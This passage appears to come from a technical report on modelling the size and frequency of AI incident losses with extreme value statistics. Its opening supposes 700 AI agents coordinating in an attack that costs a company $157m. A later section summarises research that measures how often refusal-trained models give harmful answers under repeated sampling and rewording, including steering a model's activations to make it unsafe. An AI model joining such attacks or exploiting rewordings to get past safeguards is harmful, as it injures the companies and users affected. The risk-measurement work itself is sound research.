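| How the analyst counts the attack | Incidents of any size | Incidents above $10m | Annual maximum | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack of $70m | 5 | 5 | $70m | $157m |
| Three days of about $23m each | 7 | 7 | $40m | $157m |
| 700 agents at $100,000 each | 704 | 4 | $40m | $157m |

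Splitting the attack by day raises the rate of incidents above $10m, because each day's loss is still above that threshold, while splitting it by agent lowers the rate, because none of the 700 agents' losses reaches it. Both splits remove the year's largest loss from the record and leave only the annual total unchanged.

Mixing the methods is worse. An analyst who multiplied the count of 704 in the last row by the one-in-five share of incidents above $50m in the first row would conclude that 141 such incidents happen a year, when there was only one.

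For the return period of a year's worst incident, the agents' actions should be counted as one incident. The agents coordinated with one another, so their actions were not the independent arrivals that a Poisson process requires, and Hugging Face suffered the combined loss. A developer would want to know the share of agents that joined in, about 58% (700 of 1,200), but that share is not a number of incidents per year.

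The answer would be less obvious if the agents had broken into 700 companies and cost each $2m. An insurer of one company would see a $2m incident, while a reinsurer that covered them all would see a loss of $1.4bn. The case would cross California's $1bn line only if the break-ins counted together as "a single incident", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define.

### Incidents that never reach a list

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of incidents passed each of these six filters, only about 12% would reach the database.

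AIID's yearly count also depends heavily on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. If a few of the busiest stopped, the count could fall even if the number of incidents didn't change.

The filters would probably admit a chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking customer but miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if the model did far more harm in total. Stanford HAI likewise finds that AIID's coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible incidents.

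If a database missed the same proportion of incidents at every size, its rate would be too low but its share of large incidents would be right. If the proportion missed varies with size, both can be wrong. In the constructed example, a database that caught every incident above $100m but only half of the smaller ones would show 2.1 incidents a year above $10m instead of four, and one in 129 of them would exceed $1bn instead of one in 240. Multiplying the two still gives the correct rate of one in 60 years, because the database caught all of the largest incidents. But if an analyst combined the database's share with the true rate of four a year from a more complete source, an incident above $1bn would appear to happen every 32 years.

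Large losses can also go unreported, since companies have reasons to keep them quiet. Insurers know the size of some of these losses but don't always classify them as AI losses. According to IT-Online, Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros and notes that insurers may record others as cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability claims.

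## Estimating how severe the worst incident can be

Even a perfect list of AI incidents would contain few incidents of the sizes that matter most to an insurer. In the constructed example, 20 years of records would hold about 80 incidents above $10m, but there is a 72% chance that none would exceed $1bn. If none did, an analyst who only counted incidents would estimate the rate of billion-dollar incidents as zero. For a better estimate, the analyst has to fit a curve to the large losses on record and extend it to losses larger than any recorded.

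Statisticians estimate how severe the worst incident can be in two main ways. They fit one family of curves to the worst incident of each year, or a different family to every incident above a chosen size.

### Fitting a curve to annual maxima

The analyst lists the worst loss of each year and fits a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the list. Under this distribution, the chance that a year's worst incident does no more than x of harm is

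P(annual maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/τ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale τ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive (the Fréchet case), harm has no upper limit, and the probability of exceeding a very large harm falls only as a power of its size. When ξ is negative (the Weibull case), harm cannot exceed μ − τ/ξ. When ξ is zero (the Gumbel case), the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/τ]}, and the tail probability falls exponentially.

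Most analysts fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the μ, τ and ξ that would make the recorded maxima most probable. Setting the formula equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year return level:

x_T = μ + (τ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}.

For the constructed example, the correct values are μ = $35.4m, τ = $30.3m and ξ = 0.8. For T = 100 years, −ln(0.99) is 0.01005, which raised to the power −0.8 gives 39.65. The 100-year return level is therefore 35.4 + (30.3/0.8) × (39.65 − 1), or about $1,500m. On the same curve, the worst incident of the year is below $48m in half of all years and above $227m in one year out of ten.

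### Fitting a curve to every large incident

The peaks-over-threshold method starts from individual incidents. The analyst chooses a threshold u, estimates the rate λ_u of incidents above it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) with scale σ and shape ξ to the excesses. The rate of incidents above any larger size x is then

λ(x) = λ_u × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

In the constructed example, u is $10m, λ_u is four a year, σ is $10m and ξ is 0.8. For harm above $100m, the bracket equals 8.2, which becomes 0.072 when raised to the power −1.25, so the rate is 0.288 a year. For harm above $1bn, the bracket equals 80.2 and the rate is 0.0167 a year.

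To get a return level, the analyst uses Langbein's formula to turn the return period into a rate, −ln(1 − 1/T), and solves for the size with that rate:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × {[λ_u / −ln(1 − 1/T)]^ξ − 1}.

For 100 years, 4/0.01005 is 398, and 398^0.8 is 120.2. The return level is 10 + 12.5 × 119.2, or $1,500m again.

Many analysts replace −ln(1 − 1/T) with 1/T in this formula. The documentation for the statistical software package *evgam* (Youngman, 2020) uses 1/T for threshold data but keeps the logarithm for annual maxima. The shortcut gives the size whose *average recurrence interval*, rather than return period, is T years. It raises the 100-year level only from $1,500m to $1,506m, but raises the two-year level from $48m to $63m.

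### The theorems behind the two curves

An analyst could also fit a log-normal or another curve to the same losses, but the argument for using the GEV and the GPD is based on two limit theorems.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the theorem for maxima in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved it in general in 1943. It concerns the largest of r independent losses from one distribution. This maximum tends to grow with r, so we subtract a number b_r and divide by another, a_r, to keep it on a steady scale. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches a limit as r grows, and that limit is not a single fixed value, then it is a GEV distribution. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, which approach the normal curve for many kinds of data.

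August Balkema and Laurens de Haan (1974) and James Pickands (1975) proved the theorem for excesses. As the threshold rises toward the largest possible loss, or without limit if there is none, the distribution of the excesses, divided by a suitable scale, approaches a GPD. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) states that the two theorems need equivalent conditions, so a loss distribution covered by one theorem is also covered by the other, with the same ξ.

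Most familiar distributions satisfy these conditions, but there are exceptions, such as a distribution whose tail shrinks as slowly as 1/ln x. The uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, has a ξ of −1. The normal and exponential distributions have a ξ of 0, and the Cauchy distribution, whose mean doesn't exist, has a ξ of 1.

The standard versions of both theorems assume that all the losses come from the same distribution and are independent. Matsinos (2024), in *Extreme-value Statistics*, points out that the first assumption rules out changes over time. As a warning about the second, he cites daily pollution peaks, which depend on one another because the causes of pollution last for days. AI losses could easily violate both assumptions. They could violate the first whenever a new generation of models changes what can go wrong.

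Both theorems also describe a limit, and real data may be far from it. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the normal distribution as a well-known example. Its limiting ξ is zero, but it approaches that limit so slowly that a GPD fitted to normal data has a negative ξ in practice.

This is a particular worry for annual maxima of AI incidents. A hydrologist's annual maximum may be the largest of 365 daily flows, while in the constructed example it is the largest of about four incidents above $10m. The theorem for maxima describes the limit as the number of incidents goes to infinity, so it can't justify a GEV curve for so few, and the justification has to come from the excesses over $10m.

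### Getting the annual curve from the excesses

In a Poisson process, a year has no incident above x with probability exp(−λ(x)), which is also the probability that its worst incident is no larger than x. Putting in the threshold formula for λ(x) gives, for any x above u,

P(annual maximum ≤ x) = exp{−λ_u × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The factor λ_u can move inside the bracket if it first takes the power −ξ, because raising λ_u^(−ξ) to the power −1/ξ restores λ_u:

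exp{−[λ_u^(−ξ) + ξ(x − u)/(σλ_u^ξ)]^(−1/ξ)}.

This is a GEV distribution with the same ξ. Matching the coefficient of x gives its scale, and finding the x at which the bracket equals 1 gives its location:

τ = σλ_u^ξ, and μ = u + σ(λ_u^ξ − 1)/ξ.

In the constructed example, 4^0.8 is 3.03, so τ is $30.3m and the location μ is 10 + 10 × 2.03/0.8, or $35.4m. Because λ(μ) is exactly one, incidents above $35.4m happen once a year on average.

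The result is exact for any rate, even four a year or fewer, if the arrivals are Poisson and the excesses follow a GPD. It applies only above the threshold. For the 1.83% of years with no incident above $10m, the threshold data contain no information about the size of the worst incident.

More incidents move the annual curve without changing its shape. If the rate above $10m doubled to eight a year, τ would rise to $52.8m and the 100-year level to about $2.6bn, but ξ would remain 0.8. Analysts with data on individual incidents can therefore fit both curves and check whether the two estimates of ξ agree, as they should apart from sampling error. A large gap suggests that the arrivals aren't Poisson, that the severity distribution has changed, or that the threshold is too low.

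Belzile and Davison derive the link by treating each incident as a point, with its date on one axis and its size on the other. If the points form a suitable Poisson process, the scale of the excesses above u is τ + ξ(u − μ). With the numbers above, that is 30.3 + 0.8 × (10 − 35.4), which returns the original scale of $10m. Youngman's software can use the same model to estimate the annual curve directly from large individual observations, so an analyst can fit a GEV curve without discarding all but the largest incident of each year.

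### How far the shape parameter moves the answer

The table below keeps the threshold, the rate and the scale of the constructed example and changes only ξ.

| Shape ξ | Median incident above $10m | Average recurrence interval for $1bn | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $18m | 638 years | $113m | $0.39bn | $1.3bn |
| 0.8 | $19m | 60 years | $227m | $1.5bn | $9.5bn |
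| 1.0 | $20m | 25 years | $380m | $4.0bn | $40bn |

The median incident is almost the same in all three rows, so the ordinary incidents that make up most of a record contain little information about which row is right. But the 100-year levels differ by a factor of ten. Far out in the tail, a return period ten times longer multiplies the return level by about 10^ξ, which is 3.2 in the first row and 10 in the last.

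Errors in the other inputs matter less. Doubling the rate raises the 100-year level from $1.5bn to $2.6bn, and doubling the scale raises it to $3.0bn. An analyst who borrowed the ξ of 0.65 that describes press coverage in RiskNet would get about $0.75bn, half the correct figure. At a ξ of 1, the mean loss is also infinite, so the average loss would tend to keep rising as the record grows.

The table slightly exaggerates the range of 100-year levels, because when a curve is refitted to the same data, a higher ξ usually comes with a lower σ, and the two changes partly cancel. Allowing for the usual large-sample relation between the two estimates narrows the range to roughly $0.45bn–$3.5bn. The top of that range is still about eight times the bottom, and even 80 incidents might not rule out the range of ξ that produces it.

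Belzile and Davison found a more reassuring result for summer rainfall at Padova, Italy. As they changed the threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ varied considerably, but the estimated 100-year level stayed roughly constant. However, their data ran from 1878 to 2016, so the record was longer than 100 years. Anyone estimating a 100-year AI loss would have to extrapolate far beyond the data.

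The Estimate of ξ also depends on the method. The Hill estimator, which is popular for heavy-tailed losses, averages the logarithm of the ratio of each large loss to the threshold. It is simple, and in large samples it varies less than maximum likelihood, but it works only for a positive ξ, and adding a constant to every loss changes its estimate. At Padova, it gave much higher values of ξ than maximum likelihood did, and the implied 100-year rainfall kept rising as Belzile and Davison included more of the data. In the constructed example, the Hill estimate would be about 0.90 instead of 0.80 even with unlimited incidents above $10m, and the matching return-level formula would put the 100-year incident at $2.2bn. The bias shrinks at higher thresholds, but fewer incidents remain above them.

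### What each method throws away

In the constructed example, an analyst who uses annual maxima keeps 20 losses from 20 years. One who uses a $10m threshold keeps about 80 and discards everything smaller, including the worst incident of any year that stayed below $10m. Das and Dey (2016), in *Analyzing fatal accidents in aviation using extreme value theory*, make the usual objection that annual maxima waste data. Some analysts compromise by keeping a fixed number of events from each year, such as the three largest, but Das and Dey note that this can still waste data if some years have many more extremes than others.

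In theory, neither method is always better, as Bücher and Zhou show despite a general consensus that thresholds use data more efficiently. If individual losses already follow a Fréchet distribution, which belongs to the GEV family, the analyst can treat every loss as a maximum, and the estimates improve faster with more data than threshold estimates do. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, threshold estimates improve faster. In the cases between, where both improve at the same speed, annual maxima give estimates of ξ with less variance but more bias. Bücher and Zhou also compare four combinations of method and estimator, each at its best settings, and find that thresholds with maximum likelihood have the smallest overall error.

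These comparisons of variance and bias don't carry over directly to AI losses. They cover ξ between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes the 0.8 of the constructed example. The variance result also assumes that both methods have the same number of data points, but the same 20 years yield 20 maxima or 80 excesses. With four times as many points, the threshold method looks like the better choice here, as long as the GPD fits from $10m upward.

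A heavy tail also limits the choice of estimator. Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments, which are averages that weight each observation by its rank. Bücher and Zhou note that these estimates converge on the true ξ only if ξ is below 1, and that their errors follow a normal curve in large samples only if ξ is below 0.5. Maximum likelihood has no such upper limit, so it is safer for losses like those in the example.

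If a regulator published only the worst AI loss of each year, analysts would have to use annual maxima. Maxima also have an advantage when incidents cluster, because estimating a return level from threshold exceedances then requires an extra correction, the extremal index, and a GEV fit to the maxima does not.

### Choosing the threshold

Setting the threshold too high leaves too few incidents to fit a curve, while setting it too low biases the curve by including ordinary incidents that may not follow a GPD. Belzile and Davison, who review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold, suggest that an analyst needs at least about 20 incidents above it, whatever the size of the dataset. In the constructed example, collecting 20 incidents would take five years with a threshold of $10m, 30 years with one of $50m and 69 years with one of $100m.

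Most diagnostics use a property called threshold stability. If the excesses above u follow a GPD with scale σ, those above a higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Moving the threshold in the constructed example from $10m to $50m raises the scale to $42m and cuts the rate to 0.67 a year. These changes offset each other exactly, so the rate above $1bn stays at one every 60 years. If estimates from real data change systematically as the threshold rises, the lower thresholds are probably too low.

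A *parameter stability plot* helps the analyst check whether the threshold is high enough. The analyst refits the GPD at a series of thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ and of the adjusted scale, σ_v − ξv, where σ_v is the scale at threshold v. Both should be level once the threshold is high enough. In the constructed example, the adjusted scale is $2m at thresholds of $10m, $50m and $100m.

The other common plot, the *mean excess plot*, shows how far incidents above each threshold overshoot it on average. For a GPD with a ξ below 1, this average is

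[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. In the example, incidents above $10m overshoot by $50m on average, and those above $100m overshoot by $410m. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) gives the usual rule for both plots, which is to take the lowest threshold above which the line looks straight or the estimates look constant, allowing for their uncertainty.

The mean excess plot is unreliable for losses this heavy-tailed. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the excesses have infinite variance, so one enormous loss can distort the whole plot. The mean excess itself doesn't exist when ξ is 1 or more.

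Parameter stability plots are hard to read because each point reuses most of the data behind its neighbours, so a run of similar estimates may reflect the same few losses. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) criticizes the subjectivity of reading them, since two analysts can choose different thresholds from the same plot.

Automatic rules don't remove the disagreement. In Belzile and Davison's analysis of rain at Padova, the mean excess plot seemed to stabilize toward 50mm, but an automated version of the same test chose the lowest candidate threshold, 13.58mm, which left 663 days to fit. An automated rule based on the Hill estimator chose 47.6mm, which left 54 days.

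Das and Dey's study of fatal aircraft accidents shows how much can depend on the choice of threshold. They took 15,187 accidents from 1982 to 2014 from a US government database and fitted a GPD to the death tolls above each of four thresholds. The first three columns below come from their results, and the last two are calculated from their fitted values and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Threshold, deaths | Accidents above it | Estimated ξ | 50-year level, deaths | Implied ceiling, deaths |
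|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 162 | −0.039 | 370 | 1,880 |
| 24 | 127 | −0.186 | 340 | 530 |
| 35 | 107 | −0.232 | 330 | 470 |
| 50 | 95 | −0.198 | 340 | 510 |

They chose 24, after both kinds of plot indicated a threshold of about 25. They also compared the observed death tolls, rank by rank, with those each curve predicted. The points lay close to a straight line for thresholds of 24, 35 and 50 but clearly departed from it for 15. The three acceptable thresholds give 50-year levels within about ten deaths of one another, so the choice among them hardly affects that estimate.

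The ceilings are less reliable. A negative ξ makes sense for aircraft, which have a limited number of seats, but two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977 and killed 583 people, more than the ceiling at any of the three acceptable thresholds. The collision happened before the period Das and Dey studied, so it was not in their data. AI losses have no equivalent of a seat count, so an insurer that relied on such a ceiling for them could make a much more expensive mistake.

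### Maxima over queries instead of years

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the reasoning behind annual maxima to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They take the maximum over a batch of queries instead of a year, and they measure the probability that a model answers a query harmfully, not the harm that follows.

They first showed that testing each query once misses most of the risk. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that extracts banking details, to five fairly small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure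 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimates.

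Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of it. The risk from a single query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model in use, where people ask for the same thing in many ways.

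To predict the worst query in a batch, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 rewrites, 25 for each of 309 requests. They used a random 30% of these as an evaluation set and the rest to stand in for queries after release. If F(q) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most q, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(q)^n.

If one query in 1,000 has a risk above q, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such query. Langbein used the same reasoning for floods. Angell and colleagues report that the predictions from the evaluation set were close to the results for the other 70%, across different values of q.

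A footnote in the paper treats a rate as a probability. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives the daily chance of at least one harmful answer as approximately 1, but the correct figure is 63%.

Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution of risks instead of fitting a GEV distribution. This avoids any assumption about ξ, but it can't predict risks higher than that of the worst query in the evaluation set. For any higher risk q, F(q) equals 1, so the predicted chance of exceeding q is zero, however many new queries arrive. They credit Jones and colleagues (2025) with using the limiting distributions to forecast further out. Jones and colleagues measured risk by the probability of specific handwritten answers, because sampling enough real answers would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the new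 risk estimates with the earlier extrapolation method.

The formula also assumes that queries are independent and come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. The experiment almost guaranteed this by splitting the rewrites at random, which put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The "unseen" queries were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

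Real users would break the assumption in two ways, with opposite effects. If people copied one another so that every query arrived ten times, a batch of 1,000 would contain only 100 different queries, and the chance of including one of the riskiest 0.1% would fall from 63% to under 10%. But if someone posted a wording online that got past a model's safeguards, risky queries would become more common than in the evaluation set, and the formula would understate the danger.

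## Incidents that cluster in time but differ in severity

Langbein's formula assumes Poisson counts, but AI incidents may be over-dispersed, with quiet spells interrupted by years that have a dozen. Suppose for now that the severity of each incident is independent of everything else, so a busy year brings more incidents but not larger ones. Over-dispersion then noticeably lengthens the return period of frequent incidents but barely changes that of rare ones.

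River floods can cluster in time. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (Towe, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) describes Harbertonford in Devon, which flooded 21 times in 60 years, with six of those floods between 1998 and 2000. At a constant rate, a three-year period chosen in advance would have about a 1-in-1,300 chance of six or more floods. The run is less surprising because these three years were picked out afterwards as the worst, but it still looks like more than chance.

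### Giving each year its own rate

A model can produce over-dispersed counts by drawing a new incident rate at random each year. Within the year, incidents follow a Poisson process at that rate. The rate might be high in a year when a popular AI agent has an unpatched flaw, and low the next year.

Write the year's rate as λG, where G is a positive random number with a mean of 1 and a variance of ψ. The average count is still λ, but its variance becomes

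V = λ + ψλ².

The λ is the ordinary Poisson variation around the year's own rate, and ψλ² comes from the variation in the rate itself.

If G follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, the yearly count follows a negative binomial distribution. A year with rate λG has no incidents with probability exp(−λG). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the overall chance of an empty year:

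(1 + ψλ)^(−1/ψ).

If each year's G is independent of the others, the return period follows as it did for Poisson counts. With 1/ARI in place of λ, it is

T = 1/(1 − (1 + ψ/ARI)^(−1/ψ)).

Dell'Aira and colleagues derive this generalisation of Langbein's formula from the textbook definition of the negative binomial, as the number of failures before the r-th success in a series of trials, with r = 1/ψ. Assuming a varying rate gives the same result and is easier to picture, because at a ψ of 2 the textbook definition would mean counting failures before half a success.

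As ψ approaches zero, the formula becomes Langbein's. The logarithm of the empty-year probability is −ln(1 + ψλ)/ψ. Because ln(1 + z) is close to z when z is small, this logarithm approaches −λ, and the probability approaches exp(−λ).

A negative ψ describes under-dispersion, where events are more evenly spaced than they would be by chance. Dell'Aira and colleagues give the example of moderate floods on rivers where operators control the release of water. If ψ is −1/n, the chance of an empty year is (1 − λ/n)^n, the expression Langbein used in 1949 for a river with n floods a year. No obvious mechanism would space AI incidents so evenly.

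### The constructed example with ψ = 2

At a ψ of 2, the yearly count of incidents above $10m has a mean of four and a variance of 36. This over-dispersion is severe, since Dell'Aira and colleagues already describe a ψ of 0.8 as marked. The rate is below 1.8 in half of all years and above 10.8 in one year out of ten. A third of years have no incident above $10m, compared with 1.83% under a Poisson process, and 13% have ten or more, compared with 0.8%.

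| | Harm above $10m | Harm above $100m | Harm above $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recurrence interval, years | 0.25 | 3.47 | 60 |
| Return period, Poisson counts, years | 1.02 | 3.99 | 60.5 |
| Return period, ψ = 2, years | 1.50 | 4.91 | 61.5 |
| Incidents per bad year, Poisson counts | 4.07 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Incidents per bad year, ψ = 2 | 6.00 | 1.42 | 1.02 |

A "bad year" is one with at least one incident above a given size. The return period for that size equals the average recurrence interval (ARI) multiplied by the average number of such incidents in a bad year. Clustering raises that average, so it lengthens the return period for a given ARI. Above $1bn, a bad year almost never has a second such incident, so clustering has little effect.

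If the average rate stays the same, over-dispersion therefore lowers the return levels for the worst incident of a year, mainly at short return periods. The two-year level falls from $48m to $25m, while the 100-year level falls only from $1,500m to $1,488m. Over-dispersion is a greater concern for an insurer that pays for every incident in a year, because it has to stay solvent through the 13% of years with ten or more incidents.

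The formula can also test Dell'Aira and colleagues' suggestion that over-dispersion might explain why the Tasmanian floods departed from Langbein's formula. To match the Tasmanian return periods, ψ would have to be about 1.2 at an ARI of 1.1 years, 1.7 at two years and 0.4 at five. At an ARI of ten years, the annual maxima gave a return period of 8.63 years, which no value of ψ can produce. A bad year has at least one flood, so the return period can't be shorter than the ARI. Over-dispersion may explain part of the departure, but the curves fitted to the two sets of data must explain some of it too.

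### Why the largest incidents look almost Poisson

Suppose a share s of incidents above $10m also exceeds some larger size x. In a year when incidents above $10m arrive at a rate of λG, those above x arrive at a rate of sλG. This step, which statisticians call thinning, lowers the average rate but leaves the random factor G, and therefore ψ, unchanged.

The ratio of variance to mean is 1 + ψλ, so it falls toward the Poisson value of 1 as incidents become rarer. In the example, the ratio is 9 for incidents above $10m, 1.58 above $100m and 1.03 above $1bn. Even in a year with a dozen incidents above $10m, the chance that two or more exceed $1bn is about one in 900. Dell'Aira and colleagues prove that ψ doesn't depend on the threshold. Their appendix mistakenly describes the variance-to-mean ratio as constant too, but by their own equation it falls to 1.

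For small λ, expanding the empty-year probability gives

p = λ − (1 + ψ)λ²/2 + …, and therefore T = ARI + (1 + ψ)/2 + …

With a ψ of 2, the difference between the return period and the ARI approaches 1.5 years as the ARI grows, compared with 0.5 years for Poisson counts. The extra year matters less at longer ARIs. This limit depends only on the mean and variance of the yearly count, so it holds for any count distribution with a finite variance, as long as severities are independent.

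The long-run return period does not reflect the higher risk just after a large incident. If a $1bn incident happened on 1 January, the year would probably have a high rate, and the chance of another before the end of December would be 4.8%, about three times the usual 1.6%. Towe and colleagues propose reporting a relative risk of this kind alongside the return period, because a second extreme flood within months of the first makes the public distrust the original estimate. Their model allows a year's conditions to change the size of floods as well as their number, which makes thinning more complicated.

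### When one incident leads to another

When the yearly incident rate varies randomly, incidents cluster in high-rate years even if none of them causes another. Incidents can also cluster because attackers copy each other. If a fraudster steals $20m with a cloned voice and the method becomes public, other fraudsters may try it within weeks. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) distinguishes contagion like this, which a randomly varying rate can't represent, from common factors, which it can.

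The standard model of contagion is the Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

rate at time t = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here λ₀ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier incidents, and φ describes how much an incident at time tᵢ adds to the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of incidents that one incident directly triggers.

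*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) describes the process as a family tree. Original incidents arrive at the background rate, and every incident, original or triggered, directly triggers an average of n more, where n is the branching ratio. Including the original incident, the average cluster has 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), incidents. If n is 0.5, that is two incidents. The ratio must be below 1, or the average cluster would be infinitely large.

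Suppose that the four incidents a year above $10m include an average of 4/3 originals, and the rest are their successors, so the branching ratio n is two-thirds. The average cluster then has three incidents. Over long periods, the variance-to-mean ratio of a Hawkes count is 1/(1 − n)², which is 9 here, as in the example with a ψ of 2. If successors follow quickly enough that clusters rarely run into the next year, the return periods are 1.36 years above $10m, 4.85 above $100m and 61.5 above $1bn. The mechanism behind the clustering makes some difference to the return periods of frequent incidents and almost none to those of rare ones.

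This thinning works only if an incident's severity doesn't affect how many others it triggers. In practice, a theft of $1bn would probably attract more imitators than one of $12m. Suppose the number of direct successors is proportional to the harm, with the average still at two-thirds. The mean incident does $60m of harm, so a $1bn incident would trigger about 11 others directly. Each of those would start a cluster averaging three incidents, making about 33 later incidents in all. One incident in 240 exceeds $1bn, so the expected number of further billion-dollar incidents is 0.14, compared with 0.008 if severity didn't affect copying.

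The largest incidents would then tend to come with others of similar size, and a ψ measured from ordinary incidents would not apply to them. In this version of the example, no finite ψ would apply, because the harm has infinite variance and so the yearly count does too.

### Contagion in cyberattacks

There is good evidence that cyber incidents don't follow a constant-rate Poisson process. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites research that found contagion in attacks on key internet services, and other research that found Hawkes models describe data breaches more realistically than Poisson models. It is less clear how much of the clustering comes from one attack leading to another.

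In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023), Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet fitted Hawkes models to Hackmageddon, a public list of significant cyberattacks. A standard model gave a branching ratio of 0.61, or an average cluster of 2.6 attacks. They then let the publication of software vulnerabilities also raise the attack rate, since attackers can exploit a newly published flaw without copying anyone. With the largest vulnerability database, the branching ratio fell to 0.36 and the average cluster to 1.6 attacks.

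Boumezoued and colleagues simulated events with a true branching ratio of 0.71, plus frequent outside shocks. The standard model, which ignored the shocks, estimated the ratio at 1.04, which would imply a runaway process. A model that included the shocks estimated it at 0.69.

Even 0.36 may be too high or too low as a measure of copying. The largest database added about 49 vulnerabilities a day, so in the model they may partly stand in for other slow changes in the attack rate. The model also leaves out other outside causes, such as wars. An insurer that wants to prevent attacks needs to distinguish copying from shared outside causes, because stopping one attack also prevents the attacks that would have copied it but does not remove a shared cause.

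### How to test for over-dispersion

The usual test divides the sample variance of k yearly counts by their mean, multiplies the result by k − 1, and compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The statistic roughly follows that distribution if the counts are Poisson with a constant rate.

Suppose that ten invented years have these counts:

4, 0, 9, 1, 7, 2, 8, 1, 5, 3

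The counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, so the test statistic is 9 × 10/4, or 22.5. If the counts were Poisson, the statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so they are unlikely to be Poisson. Solving V = λ + ψλ² for ψ gives an estimate of (10 − 4)/4², or about 0.38.

Now put the same ten counts in a different order:

0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9

The test statistic is still 22.5, because the test does not depend on the order of the years. But in this record the count grows steadily by about one incident a year, and an analyst who mistook that growth for over-dispersion would expect four incidents next year instead of ten. To avoid this error, an analyst can fit the trend first and then test whether the counts vary around it more than Poisson counts would. For a trend without extra dispersion, Dell'Aira and colleagues keep Langbein's original formula but redefine its inputs.

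Hackmageddon's count of attacks rose every year, from 1,310 in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022, and the variance of the five yearly counts is about 148 times their mean. A straight-line trend accounts for 93% of that variance, and the variance around the line is about 13 times the mean. Boumezoued and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between attack counts in consecutive months, but a rising trend would produce much of that correlation even without contagion.

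The same problem affects estimates of the branching ratio, n, from counts. Rearranging the variance formula for a Hawkes process gives n = 1 − √(mean/variance) for long periods. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) uses an estimator of this type for company failures and warns that variation from the economic cycle can distort the result.

An analyst who has the date of each incident can also look at the gaps between incidents. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, these gaps follow an exponential distribution. Towe and colleagues found more short gaps between floods on a river in south Devon than expected under that distribution. This held at all three thresholds they tried, even after they treated peaks close together as a single flood.

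Monthly counts give more data points than yearly ones, but converting a monthly ψ to a yearly ψ depends on how long the random rate lasts. If it lasts all year, the two are equal. If a new rate is drawn independently each month, the yearly ψ is one twelfth of the monthly one, because months with high and low rates average out.

Thinning leaves ψ unchanged, so it is best to estimate ψ at a low threshold, where there are more incidents. Repeating the estimate at a somewhat higher threshold checks the assumption that ψ stays the same. In the constructed example, a much larger ψ at $50m than at $10m would suggest that severe incidents cluster more strongly than incidents in general.

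### Dispersion in AI incident records

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only published analysis that tests AI incidents for over-dispersion. It covers two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database.

The first set has 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles over 128 months. Grouping the incidents by the month they happened gives counts with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, only 1.2 times the mean. The counts rise over time, and a trend of the estimated size would account for roughly two-fifths of the excess variance. Once Abraham and colleagues allowed for the trend, a negative binomial model fitted barely better than a Poisson one.

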